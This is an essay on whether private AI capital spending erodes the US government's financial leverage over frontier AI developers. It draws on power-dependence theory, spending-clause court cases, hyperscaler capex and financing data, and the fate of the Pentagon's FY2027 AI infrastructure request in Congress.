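# Whether private AI capital spending weakens the state's financial leverage over developers

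## What does it mean for a government to have financial leverage over an AI developer?

Governments have often shaped new technologies by paying for them early. The usual American example is the internet, which grew out of ARPANET, a government research network. In the early 1990s Al Gore, then a senator, pushed legislation to fund its expansion. A student who demonstrated the research to Gore in 1992 recalls in Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026) that nobody could be sure it would succeed.

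Artificial intelligence has grown mostly on private money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, four American companies that run data centres at the largest scale ("hyperscalers"), plan to spend about $720–740 billion on buildings, chips, power equipment and other long-lived assets in 2026, most of it for AI. The largest federal request for government-owned AI infrastructure is $46 billion, about a sixteenth as much, and Congress has not funded it. Defence contracts are smaller still. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the Pentagon set aside more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work with nine notable AI firms, though the ceilings on those contracts are much higher.

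Whether the US government can still buy influence over AI developers depends on what one means by influence.

Financial leverage here means the ability to change a company's decisions by giving money, withholding it or attaching conditions to it. (In corporate finance, the term means borrowing to increase returns.) Control is the power to decide what a developer trains, what it releases, what it refuses to do and who may use the result. A developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are examples, and some developers are also hyperscalers.

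A government can have financial leverage over a developer without controlling it. An agency that pays a developer to adapt a model for military hospitals influences that decision but has no say over the next release. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, defines control as custody of the models, authority over their release, rules of access and the final right to decide, and treats ownership of the company as secondary. The essay opens with the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic early that year. Anthropic had already put its model Claude into classified government systems. It supported lawful national-security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected to those exceptions. Both sides wanted Claude to be useful to the state but disagreed over who sets the limits.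 As a customer, the government had some leverage over Anthropic, but the dispute shows that it lacked control.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out the most useful account of where such leverage comes from. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as something a person or group simply has. To say that someone "has power" is empty, he argued, until one adds over whom. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and he tied it to B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B cares about the things A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere. His central claim is an equation:

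P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A government and an AI developer depend on each other, and each one's power over the other equals the other's dependence on it. Either party's advantage is its own power minus the other's.

Emerson gives the example of a home builder who depends on a loan agency more the more he wants the house, and less the more capital other agencies will lend him. Financial leverage over an AI developer takes the same form, with the developer as the builder and the government as the lender. Emerson added that the cost of the alternatives also matters, so a second lender that charges twice the interest only partly reduces the builder's dependence on the first.

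A's wealth does not appear in the equation, so a rich government has no financial hold on a company that wants nothing from it, while a poor one may have a strong hold on a company that cannot get the same thing anywhere else. Emerson also defined power as a potential that becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather not do. A quiet relationship between a ministry and a developer is therefore poor evidence that the ministry is weak. He did not confine power to the matter in which the dependence arises. On his account, a government could use a developer's reliance on it for electricity to win a concession about model releases, unless law or custom forbids it.

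Governments and developers depend on each other, so private spending could weaken a government's leverage in two ways. Developers gain other sources of money, and the government comes to need them more for jobs, tax revenue and military capability. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) point to Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7% of GDP in 2024. They argue that such dependence could let AI firms avoid strict oversight by threatening to move. Comparing budgets does not capture this second effect.

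Emerson's scheme gives four ways to correct an imbalance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one offers, find it elsewhere, make the stronger party care more about what the weaker one offers in return, or cut off the stronger party's other sources. If the government has become the weaker party, it could make do with less capable models, build its own, offer developers something they badly want, such as quick permits, or restrict their access to foreign capital and chips. Of these, only building its own systems would require sums anywhere near the $46 billion request.

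The scheme gives directions but no amounts, and Emerson declined to propose a single way of measuring dependence. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik came closer to a measure in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), which examines organisations that rely on outsiders for resources and reports two studies that bear directly on governments. In the first, Israeli managers were willing to give up more return to invest in a government-created development area when the government accounted for a larger share of their firm's sales. The second examined American defence contractors' compliance with affirmative action law on the employment of women. Firms that depended more on the government gave more positive replies to women who asked about jobs.

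Both findings are correlations, and the concessions were modest. A manager saying he would accept a lower return on one investment is a much smaller concession than a developer shelving a finished model. The contractors also had a legal duty, so fear of the law may explain their replies as well as fear of lost sales. Still, the Israeli study is instructive because it measured the government's share of the firm's own sales and did not use the government's share of national investment.

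Companies try to reduce their dependence on others. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, summarize Pfeffer and Salancik's 1978 book as advising top managers to choose the least constraining arrangement that still reduces dependence and uncertainty. The options, from least to most constraining, are keeping alternative suppliers or buyers, growing so large that others cannot let the company fail, joining trade associations, forming joint ventures, giving a board seat to the party that holds the resource, and merging. Davis and Cobb question some of the evidence. Pfeffer and Salancik tested their claims about mergers and shared directors on whole industries, and a pattern that holds across industries need not hold for any single firm. They also reported shared directors among "competitors", which American law has forbidden since 1914, so their industry categories were probably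 too broad. This criticism does not apply to the two government studies, but it suggests that the theory is better at identifying where one party may have leverage over another than at predicting how strong that leverage will be.

### How much money is a lot?

American constitutional law offers a rough scale for financial leverage, because the Supreme Court has had to decide when conditions on federal money give a state no real choice. In 1984 Congress told the secretary of transportation to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, where 19-year-olds could buy weak beer, sued. In the 1987 opinion, reprinted in part in Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist called the threat "relatively mild encouragement". South Dakota had argued that the programme's success showed how coercive it was,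 but Rehnquist answered that success alone does not make a condition unconstitutional.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 threatened states with a larger loss. It required them to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that the states and the federal government fund together. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including what it already received. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice John Roberts called this threat "a gun to the head". According to his opinion, as excerpted in Teaching American History's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget, while a state that rejected the Medicaid expansion stood to lose more than 10%.

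The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (July 2012) notes that Roberts drew no line between those two points and that few federal programmes come near Medicaid in size.

Both cases concern states, which have a constitutional standing that companies lack, so the figures can serve only as a scale for AI developers. For an imaginary developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, half of one percent is $250 million and a tenth is $5 billion. The $5.8 billion that the Bulletin counted across nine firms would exceed the $5 billion mark only if nearly all of it went to that one company.

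Even as a scale, the share of the budget is incomplete, because it measures what the recipient has at stake, which is half of Emerson's definition, but not the recipient's alternatives. A developer can sell shares to replace lost government money, at least while investors are willing, but a state that loses its Medicaid money cannot. Losing a tenth of its budget may therefore hurt a developer less than it would hurt a state, though it may hurt a developer with heavy debts and little cash more.

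According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has generally protected the constitutional rights of private recipients of federal money more than those of states. One theory attributes this to unequal bargaining power, especially where only the government can supply the benefit. The Court has been most tolerant of conditions on how recipients spend the federal money itself. In *Rust v. Sullivan*, for instance, it let the government forbid abortion counselling in federally funded family-planning projects, but the organisations running those projects could still offer it in physically and financially separate places. By analogy, a grant to a developer could probably govern the work that the grant pays for. Using the same grant to dictate what the developer releases from its privately funded laboratory would be much harder, and a government worried about frontier models would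 most want control over those releases.

### The ways public money reaches a company

A government can have financial leverage over an AI developer through several roles, not only by giving grants. As a funder, it pays for research or facilities through an appropriation, a law by which Congress lets an agency spend a stated sum. As a customer, it buys models, computing time or services, and the company risks losing those sales. As a shareholder, it owns part of the company and may hold votes or a veto, so its influence does not depend on a threat to stop paying. It can also lend to the company, or rescue it when private lenders have withdrawn. As a tax authority, it can lower or raise the company's taxes. The company has different things to lose and different alternatives in each case.

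A government's leverage is clearest when it is a developer's lender of last resort, because the developer has no other lender to turn to. The developer may depend on the government almost completely, even if the loan is small compared with a year's private investment. Tax relief can be worth billions to a company, but it gives officials little leverage when every firm that meets the statutory test receives it automatically, because they have little to withhold from any one firm.

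### The erosion argument

The claim that private spending has ended the state's ability to buy control can be set out in four steps:

1. Private spending on AI far exceeds public spending.
2. A government's financial leverage over developers depends on the public share of that spending.
3. No appropriation that Congress would plausibly pass could close the gap.
4. So the state must use other means if it wants control.

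Singh and Reuel come close to this argument but do not make all of it. They describe AI companies as beginning to rival sovereign states in political, economic and technical power. They also list ways for governments to push back, including antitrust suits, fines, tariffs, export controls, compulsory safety evaluations and the threat to cut companies off from the electricity grid. Almost none of these involves outspending the companies; the main exception is hiring AI developers into government so that it relies less on private firms. They mostly class subsidies and research funding as things states do that make companies stronger. However, they do not treat the relationship as zero-sum, and they give examples of each side strengthening the other.

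A rival view holds that the state can gain control step by step, without spending large sums or taking over companies. This process is called soft nationalization, and The Cairo Review essay claims that it is already under way in the United States. In the essay's account, the government first gains visibility through model evaluations, security requirements, and reports on large training runs and computing clusters. It then makes permission conditional, with limits on who may use certain models and a government say over the riskiest capabilities. Next, it becomes part of companies' operations through classified development, priority access to chips and power, and military procurement on which companies come to depend. Outright nationalization remains a last resort, after a crisis or after everything else has failed.

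The essay's evidence comes from recent episodes. The Biden administration used the 1950 Defense Production Act to demand safety-test results from developers. A 2026 executive order rejected licensing but invited developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. That year officials also directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, apparently without any payment. In these episodes, officials gained information about models and some influence over releases. The episodes are weaker evidence of a lasting system of oversight, because the 30-day arrangement is voluntary and much about the Fable 5 episode remains classified or disputed.

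If the essay is right, the erosion argument's conclusion may be true but its reasoning unnecessary, because governments would prefer cheap instruments even if they could match private budgets. Money still matters, since procurement dependence is part of the third stage. The essay lists procurement among the things that labs need from the state, along with chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets.

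The second premise looks weakest. The figures clearly support the first, and the third is a reasonable bet about Congress, although it matters only if the gap has to be closed. The second measures leverage by the public share of all AI spending, but on Emerson's account leverage comes from one company's dependence on one government. South Dakota's case is also evidence against it. Congress pressed the state to raise its drinking age by threatening to withhold less than half of one percent of its budget, and the state itself complained of how well the programme had worked. Such a small sum probably worked in large part because the change cost the states little.

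Private capital probably does weaken the government's leverage as a funder. It is an alternative that lowers dependence in Emerson's sense, and a developer that can raise tens of billions from investors has little reason to accept conditions for a grant of a few hundred million. The argument is much less convincing when the government is a customer offering something that others cannot, or a lender that steps in after the markets have closed.

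The premise that private spending weakens the state's leverage therefore needs testing separately for each role the state plays. It would be undermined if a company gave up something it valued for public money that made up a small part of its sector's spending. A company that lost a large contract with little harm, because private buyers or investors were ready to replace the money, would be evidence for it. Much also depends on how secure the private money is, since a developer that pays for its data centres from its own earnings is in a very different position from one that must go back to lenders every few months.

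## How much do private companies spend on AI, and where does the money come from?

How secure private AI funding is depends on where it comes from. Most of it passes through the four hyperscalers, whose spending on long-lived assets (capital expenditure, or "capex") rose from about $245 billion in 2024 to about $410 billion in 2025. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026.

| Capex, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | All of 2026, forecast in October |
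| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 77.7 | 128.3 | 75.8 or 78.7 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 75.6 | 118.0 | 45.2 | about 170 |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | 245 | 410 | 207 or 210 | 720–740 |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a post on a blog that tracks this spending every quarter, collects the companies' own forecasts. In January the same companies had expected a little over $640 billion. For 2024 and 2025, the Amazon figures are the difference between operating cash flow and free cash flow in Amazon's results. The other figures are the totals each company reported, except that Microsoft's are sums of four quarters because its financial year starts in July. Fitzgerald writes that spending in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 84% of all spending in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion, close to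 the table's.

Part of the 2026 total is still planned spending. By the end of September the four had spent just over $515 billion, so they must spend more than $200 billion in the last quarter to reach the bottom of the range. Microsoft has cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, puts third-quarter capital spending at $207 billion, while Fitzgerald puts it at over $210 billion. The difference comes entirely from how they count Amazon's spending. Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat as purchases because the tenant gets most of the use of the asset. The lower figure appears to count Amazon's cash spending minus proceeds from asset sales and incentives, as Amazon does when it calculates its free cash flow. The gap of about $3 billion is half of what the Pentagon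 set aside in a year for nine AI firms.

Oracle and SpaceX now spend on a similar scale. Oracle, a software company that builds data centres for AI developers, expects capex of $90–95 billion in the financial year ending in May 2027, up from about $55.7 billion the year before, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). SpaceX, which now includes the developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June. Finance.ua reports that it plans to invest $88.1 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027 in its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. The 2027 figure is hard to believe without more evidence, since it exceeds what Amazon, a far larger business, expects to spend in 2026. Adding Oracle and SpaceX to the four would bring the 2026 total to roughly $900 billion, although Oracle's year ends five months later and SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites.

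### Counting the same building twice

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, so the payments they have promised appear in cloud providers' accounts as contracted revenue. Oracle reported $664 billion in contracted revenue. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft together had nearly $1.7 trillion in mid-2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to 许's article *美股科技巨头财报季留下的悬念* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. These totals also include contracts with ordinary business customers. In *Amazon (Q3 Results)*, the British broker Hargreaves Lansdown suggests that Amazon's contracts come from a wide mix of customers rather than a handful of AI laboratories.

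OpenAI has agreed to lease 8 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years at a campus in southern Ohio, according to Banyan Hill, a publisher of investment newsletters. That is enough electricity for several million homes.

Adding developers' commitments to rent data centres to cloud companies' capital spending counts much of the same money twice. Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre for $10 billion and a developer agrees to rent it for $15 billion over ten years. Adding the two figures gives $25 billion, but the rent includes the money the cloud company uses to recover its $10 billion construction cost, as well as to cover electricity and staff and make a profit.

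The large companies also rent from one another. Oracle builds for both Meta and OpenAI, and Meta has signed a new agreement with Amazon's cloud unit. Alphabet's chief financial officer expects using other firms' cloud capacity to reduce the company's profit margins, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of long-term purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Some of this will become capex when the equipment arrives, so adding it to later years' capex would again count it twice. Rent and electricity are running costs and will never become capex. The commitments do show how far ahead these companies have committed to spending. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft added nearly $900 billion of them in the three months to June alone,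 according to *美股财报季后的思考* (2026), a review of the summer's results by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

When a cloud company owns part of a developer that rents its computing, as Amazon does with Anthropic, some of the investment can come back as rent. Amazon (2026) recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from its Anthropic investments. A rise in the value of a stake counts towards profit but provides no cash to buy chips until the owner sells. Amazon's net income more than tripled that quarter, while its free cash flow over the previous twelve months was negative. Cash flow is therefore a better guide than profit to whether a company can fund its own spending.

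### What the totals include

Most, but not all, of the $720–740 billion is for AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. Its cloud unit accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the $78.7 billion Fitzgerald counts for the third quarter. (Fitzgerald puts the share above 73%, which does not fit those two numbers.) Even within the cloud unit, some servers host websites and company databases that have little to do with AI.

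The forecasts also include spending outside the United States. Microsoft opened 31 data centres on five continents in the second quarter, so comparing the four companies' total with the American federal budget overstates what they spend in the United States.

Much of the money buys equipment that will not last long. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. At Microsoft, short-lived assets such as processors took about three-quarters of capex that quarter. Their share had been about two-thirds in the previous three quarters and half in the same quarter a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Alphabet's servers from that quarter cost up to $33 billion, so replacing them at the same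 price would take about $5.5 billion a year over six years. As the stock of chips grows, replacing old ones will take a larger share of each year's capex. A company that stops spending will therefore lose capacity within a few years.

Some of the growth also comes from higher prices for the same equipment. Amazon raised its 2026 forecast by $20 billion in the summer, mainly because memory chip prices had risen. Microsoft said in April that more expensive chips would add $25 billion to its spending this year.

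Companies' capital spending totals leave out some spending on buildings they do not own. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease both sites once they are ready. The other investors' share, about $33 billion, will not count as Meta's capital spending, although Meta's rent will repay them.

### The end of the cash surplus

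Until 2026 the largest companies paid for their data centres mostly from operating cash flow, the cash their existing businesses bring in. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending. When it is negative, a company has to draw on its savings, borrow or sell shares.

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion, Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion. In the same quarter a year earlier, the three companies had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

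A single quarter's figures can mislead because companies pay for servers in large batches, so TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026) advises reading Meta's shortfall over several quarters. Meta's capex was $34.91 billion, slightly more than the $32.79 billion its operations brought in. A European Commission fine and a build-up of inventory for chip sales also affected Alphabet's figure.

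Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. Amazon (2026) reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, even though its operating cash flow had grown by 29% to $168.3 billion. Amazon also had negative free cash flow of $23.5 billion in the twelve months to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026). Its free cash flow was positive again by 2024, so a negative figure need not mean distress.

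Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) summarises the best overall measure, a Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle from January to September 2026. Their operations generated a record $542.9 billion in cash, but they spent $556.9 billion on capex, the first time since 2011 that capex had exceeded the cash they generated. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

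The $14 billion shortfall is only about 2.5% of capex. Revenue from advertising, software and cloud customers still covers nearly all of the construction, and the companies' accounts do not suggest that debt is funding the boom as a whole. But the companies no longer have a surplus, even after making the easiest saving, which was to cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion. Alphabet and Meta, which spent $66.5 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025, made none in 2026. Further savings would have to come from dividends, which shareholders regard as a firmer promise, or from building less.

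### Bonds, new shares and help from suppliers

The same five companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24 (2026). They needed about $65 billion over that period to cover the capex shortfall, dividends and buybacks, so part of the borrowing must have gone to repaying older debt or building up cash for later construction. The $65 billion figure slightly understates the need for money, because it subtracts Microsoft's surplus from the other companies' deficits, and those companies cannot spend that surplus.

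For now, the strongest borrowers have modest debts relative to their income. Hargreaves Lansdown puts Amazon's net debt at $157.7 billion including leases, which is less than its operations generate in cash in a year. Amazon could in principle repay that debt within a year if it stopped building.

Companies are also raising money through other securities. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of them, and Meta announced plans for $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. Meta told shareholders in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). From January, Meta will have a new class of listed non-voting shares, which lets it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to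 *Meta-Aktie* (2026).

Under that last arrangement, Meta expects private investors to put in very large sums and accept no say over what the company does. If a government tried to buy influence by attaching conditions on model releases to its money, its offer would look less attractive, even at a lower rate of return.

Oracle relies more on outside money. It plans to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity to help fund construction. It expects capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and to fall in 2029, when it says growth will pay for itself, according to 聯合新聞網 (2026), a Taiwanese news site. Until then, Oracle needs investors to keep believing that its customers will pay, and OpenAI is one of the most important.

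OpenAI needs help to convince lenders. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with OpenAI's leases at the Ohio campus, which SB Energy, an energy developer, is building on federal land. Under this kind of guarantee, the guarantor pays the landlord, up to a limit, if the tenant cannot, so lenders financing the buildings can rely on Nvidia's credit as well as OpenAI's. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and will supply the campus with chips and networking equipment. Earlier estimates put the cost of a campus of this size at $500 billion or more, so the guarantee covers at most about a fifth of it.

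Nvidia is thus helping a customer pay for Nvidia's own products. Suppliers have long lent to their customers, and the practice is sensible when the customer is financially sound but short of cash. But if demand for AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips just as landlords called on its guarantees. OpenAI now depends on Nvidia for both its chips and part of its credit.

Nvidia plans to use the method more widely, aiming to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said Nvidia could back up to $125 billion of this. Several of these partners are large providers of private credit, which consists of loans that investment funds make directly and do not sell on the public bond market. Such loans can suit a single data centre whose rent repays the debt, but they are harder for outsiders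 to track because their terms are usually private. Banyan Hill, which reports both Nvidia arrangements, sells investment advice and is enthusiastic about the boom, although it gives specific sums. Alphabet also provided guarantees to some infrastructure companies in 2025.

### Forecasts for 2027

All four companies expect to spend more next year. Alphabet predicts a significant increase, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend a combined $1 trillion. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend as much as $1.163 trillion, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24. That shortfall would be 14% of capital spending, compared with 2.5% in the first nine months of 2026. Goldman Sachs expects the companies' borrowing to grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

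These forecasters have interests in the outcome. Banks earn fees when companies sell bonds and shares, so a funding shortfall would bring them business. Goldman Sachs is also a partner in Nvidia's financing plan. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told investors "We can fund this plan", sells the cloud capacity that the plan would pay for. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, and the companies' own guidance also indicates that spending will rise, though the size of the increase is less certain. In July, Wall Street estimates compiled by FactSet totaled about $1.6 trillion for the four companies over 2026 and 2027. Subtracting this year's guidance leaves roughly $870 billion for 2027, almost $300 billion below Bank of America's upper figure, though the bank may be counting more companies.

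Spending could also fall short for lack of equipment, as Microsoft's late deliveries suggest, or because investors lose patience. When Alphabet reported its third-quarter results, its shares fell by almost 13% in a day and it lost $500 billion in market value (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet has so far kept its forecast for 2026 and its promise of a significant increase in 2027, though a few days is too short a time to judge whether the loss will change its plans.

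### Companies that need lenders and companies that do not

Shareholders have little hold over Alphabet because it does not need their permission or, for most of its spending, their money. Microsoft is the clearest example of a company that pays from its own profits and so depends on nobody for finance. It covered its third-quarter capital spending, had $18.6 billion left over and repaid $4.85 billion of debt, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*. A government would therefore gain almost no leverage by offering it a loan.

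A company depends more on its lenders when it would be harder for it to stop borrowing. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could return to a surplus by building more slowly, at the risk of falling behind their rivals. They can also choose among many lenders, so in Emerson's terms their dependence on any one of them is low. Oracle has less room to slow down, because it has promised capacity to customers and needs outside money to build it. OpenAI has committed to 20 years of rent and relies on Nvidia's guarantee for part of its credit. If private lenders withdrew, Oracle and OpenAI would have to find another source of money quickly, while Microsoft could carry on without them.

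## How much could the federal government spend on AI?

The federal government has far more money than any other lender Oracle or OpenAI could turn to. For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $1,450 billion for the Pentagon alone, about twice what the four hyperscalers plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. How much of that could go to AI depends on Congress and on a process in which funding can be lost at several stages.

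### From a request to a payment

The president's budget request has no legal force. Congress normally responds with two kinds of law. An authorization act sets policy and recommends spending levels. The Pentagon's is the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which "does not provide budget authority", according to a Congressional Research Service explanation quoted in Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk*. An appropriation does provide that authority, so Forecast International's *After the Shutdown* (2025) treats the appropriations bill as the one that settles the Pentagon's budget.

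Once an appropriation is law, the agency can obligate the money, which means signing a contract or placing an order that binds the government to pay. The payment is called an outlay. Outlays on a construction project can come years after the appropriation because the contractor bills as the work proceeds.

Most of the Pentagon's money is discretionary, meaning that appropriations committees vote on it every year. Mandatory spending comes from other laws and does not need a yearly vote. The Senate can create mandatory spending by simple majority through reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes. A party with a narrow majority can therefore use reconciliation to pay for things the other party opposes.

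Annual spending votes make it hard for the government to promise money far ahead. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials from committing funds that Congress has not yet appropriated. With some exceptions, such as leases on buildings, an agency can offer a company an option to renew but cannot bind a future Congress to pay for it. Congress sometimes approves multiyear contracts, mainly for weapons, but Senate appropriators want to fund even these through the annual bills. A federal programme that promised to help pay OpenAI's 20 years of rent in Ohio would need the agreement of ten successive Congresses.

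When Congress misses its funding deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at existing funding levels. A programme that received nothing the year before therefore gets nothing by default, and stopgaps normally forbid the Pentagon from starting new projects. Congress can write exceptions, known as anomalies, but lawmakers have to agree on each one.

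Congress has also capped discretionary spending by law, under the Budget Control Act from fiscal 2012 to 2021 and under a second law in fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to War on the Rocks.

### The $46 billion request

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary money and $350 billion in mandatory money, which Congress would have to pass through reconciliation. The often-quoted total of $1.5 trillion covers all national defence, including work outside the department. Republicans also used reconciliation in 2025 to approve about $150 billion for defence, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

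The large AI infrastructure request was entirely in the mandatory part of the budget request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", $53.6 billion for drones, and $2.9 billion for two smaller AI items. It also includes a request for $20 billion to support the Pentagon's lending to companies.

The department's complaint was that its units had been buying small, disconnected clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, whenever they needed them. It wanted to replace these with a common system in four parts:

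- "foundational backbone" infrastructure;
- regional computing centres inside and outside the continental United States, to support a "strategic training core" and to work beside the military's combatant commands;
- small computing units in containers, for use in the field;
- investment in some facilities that contractors would own and operate.

The government would therefore own most, but not all, of the new infrastructure. The overview gives no split between government and contractor facilities, no number of sites, and no total for chips or electricity.

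The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) requests $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal", meaning hardened data centres at several sites, secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence, and their first GPUs and supercomputers. This is probably part of the $46 billion, since both requests fall under the same heading and describe similar work, although the department does not say so. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports another procurement line of $4.2 billion, which is probably one part of the programme, though the article treats it as the whole. Neither the AI Arsenal nor the $4.2 billion line had any discretionary money, and the smaller line had received nothing in the two previous years.

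A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the AI Arsenal would support AI across the whole federal government (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*). That could give civilian agencies an alternative to renting from Amazon or Microsoft. This would make the government less dependent on cloud companies, but it would not make developers more dependent on the government. The Pentagon would still have to buy the chips, and DefenseScoop describes a department hurrying to bring commercial AI models into its operations. With its own data centres, the Pentagon could run those models without a cloud company's permission, but it would still need a developer to supply them unless it used the "training core" to build its own models.

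### What Congress did with it

House appropriators moved first, proposing $1.072 trillion in discretionary money in June, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). They did not try to absorb the mandatory request. They gave Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project, the roughly $400 million he had requested in discretionary funds, but House Appropriations Committee Democrats noted that they left out the other $17.1 billion. In its report, the committee called the administration's funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that purchases the Pentagon must repeat every year belong in annual bills. On AI infrastructure, the bill requires scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases, according to Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026).

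Reconciliation begins with a budget resolution that sets how much committees may spend. MeriTalk (2026) reported in mid-October that the House had passed one with $60 billion for defence, mostly to replace munitions and pay for wars already under way. That was about a sixth of what the Pentagon had asked for, and only $14 billion more than the AI infrastructure line alone. The Senate had not acted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still described $350 billion as a minimum.

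Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee took a different approach, reported on November 19. Their bill of nearly $1.1 trillion moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into regular funding. Their summary, *Defense, 2027*, gives the aim as "stable, sustainable, and predictable funding". The money went to munitions, Golden Dome, F-35 fighters, drones and defences against drones.

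The committee and MeriTalk do not list AI infrastructure among the programmes receiving this money. By a rough calculation, little seems to have been left over. The bill has $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, $5.7 billion for the F-35, $5 billion for drone and counter-drone groups and $5.3 billion for space networks and sensors, a total of $66 billion. If all of that came from the mandatory request, about $3 billion remained for everything else, less than a tenth of the AI infrastructure request. Some of the munitions money may already have been in the discretionary request, which would leave more for other programmes.

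Even favoured programmes lost money in the move. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, the senators warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" Golden Dome, yet gave it only a little over half of the total the president wanted.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and take control on January 3, 2027. Until then Republicans could still pass a reconciliation bill alone, and Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reports that the president urged them to. But Senate Republicans had cut their plans sharply before the election. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).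 He thought a smaller one might pass if it dealt with the costs of Venezuela and Iran. Defense Daily's *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP’s $350 Billion, Coons Says* reports that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, saw "no path forward".

Adam Smith, who is due to chair the House Armed Services Committee from January, opposes a defence budget above $1 trillion. An unnamed person familiar with the planning also expects Democrats to approve about that much (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*). The White House (2026) puts total defence funding for fiscal 2026 at $1 trillion, including reconciliation money, so Smith's limit would hold spending at that level. The Senate committee's bill already seems to omit the AI infrastructure, and it would still need to be cut by nearly $100 billion to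 meet the limit.

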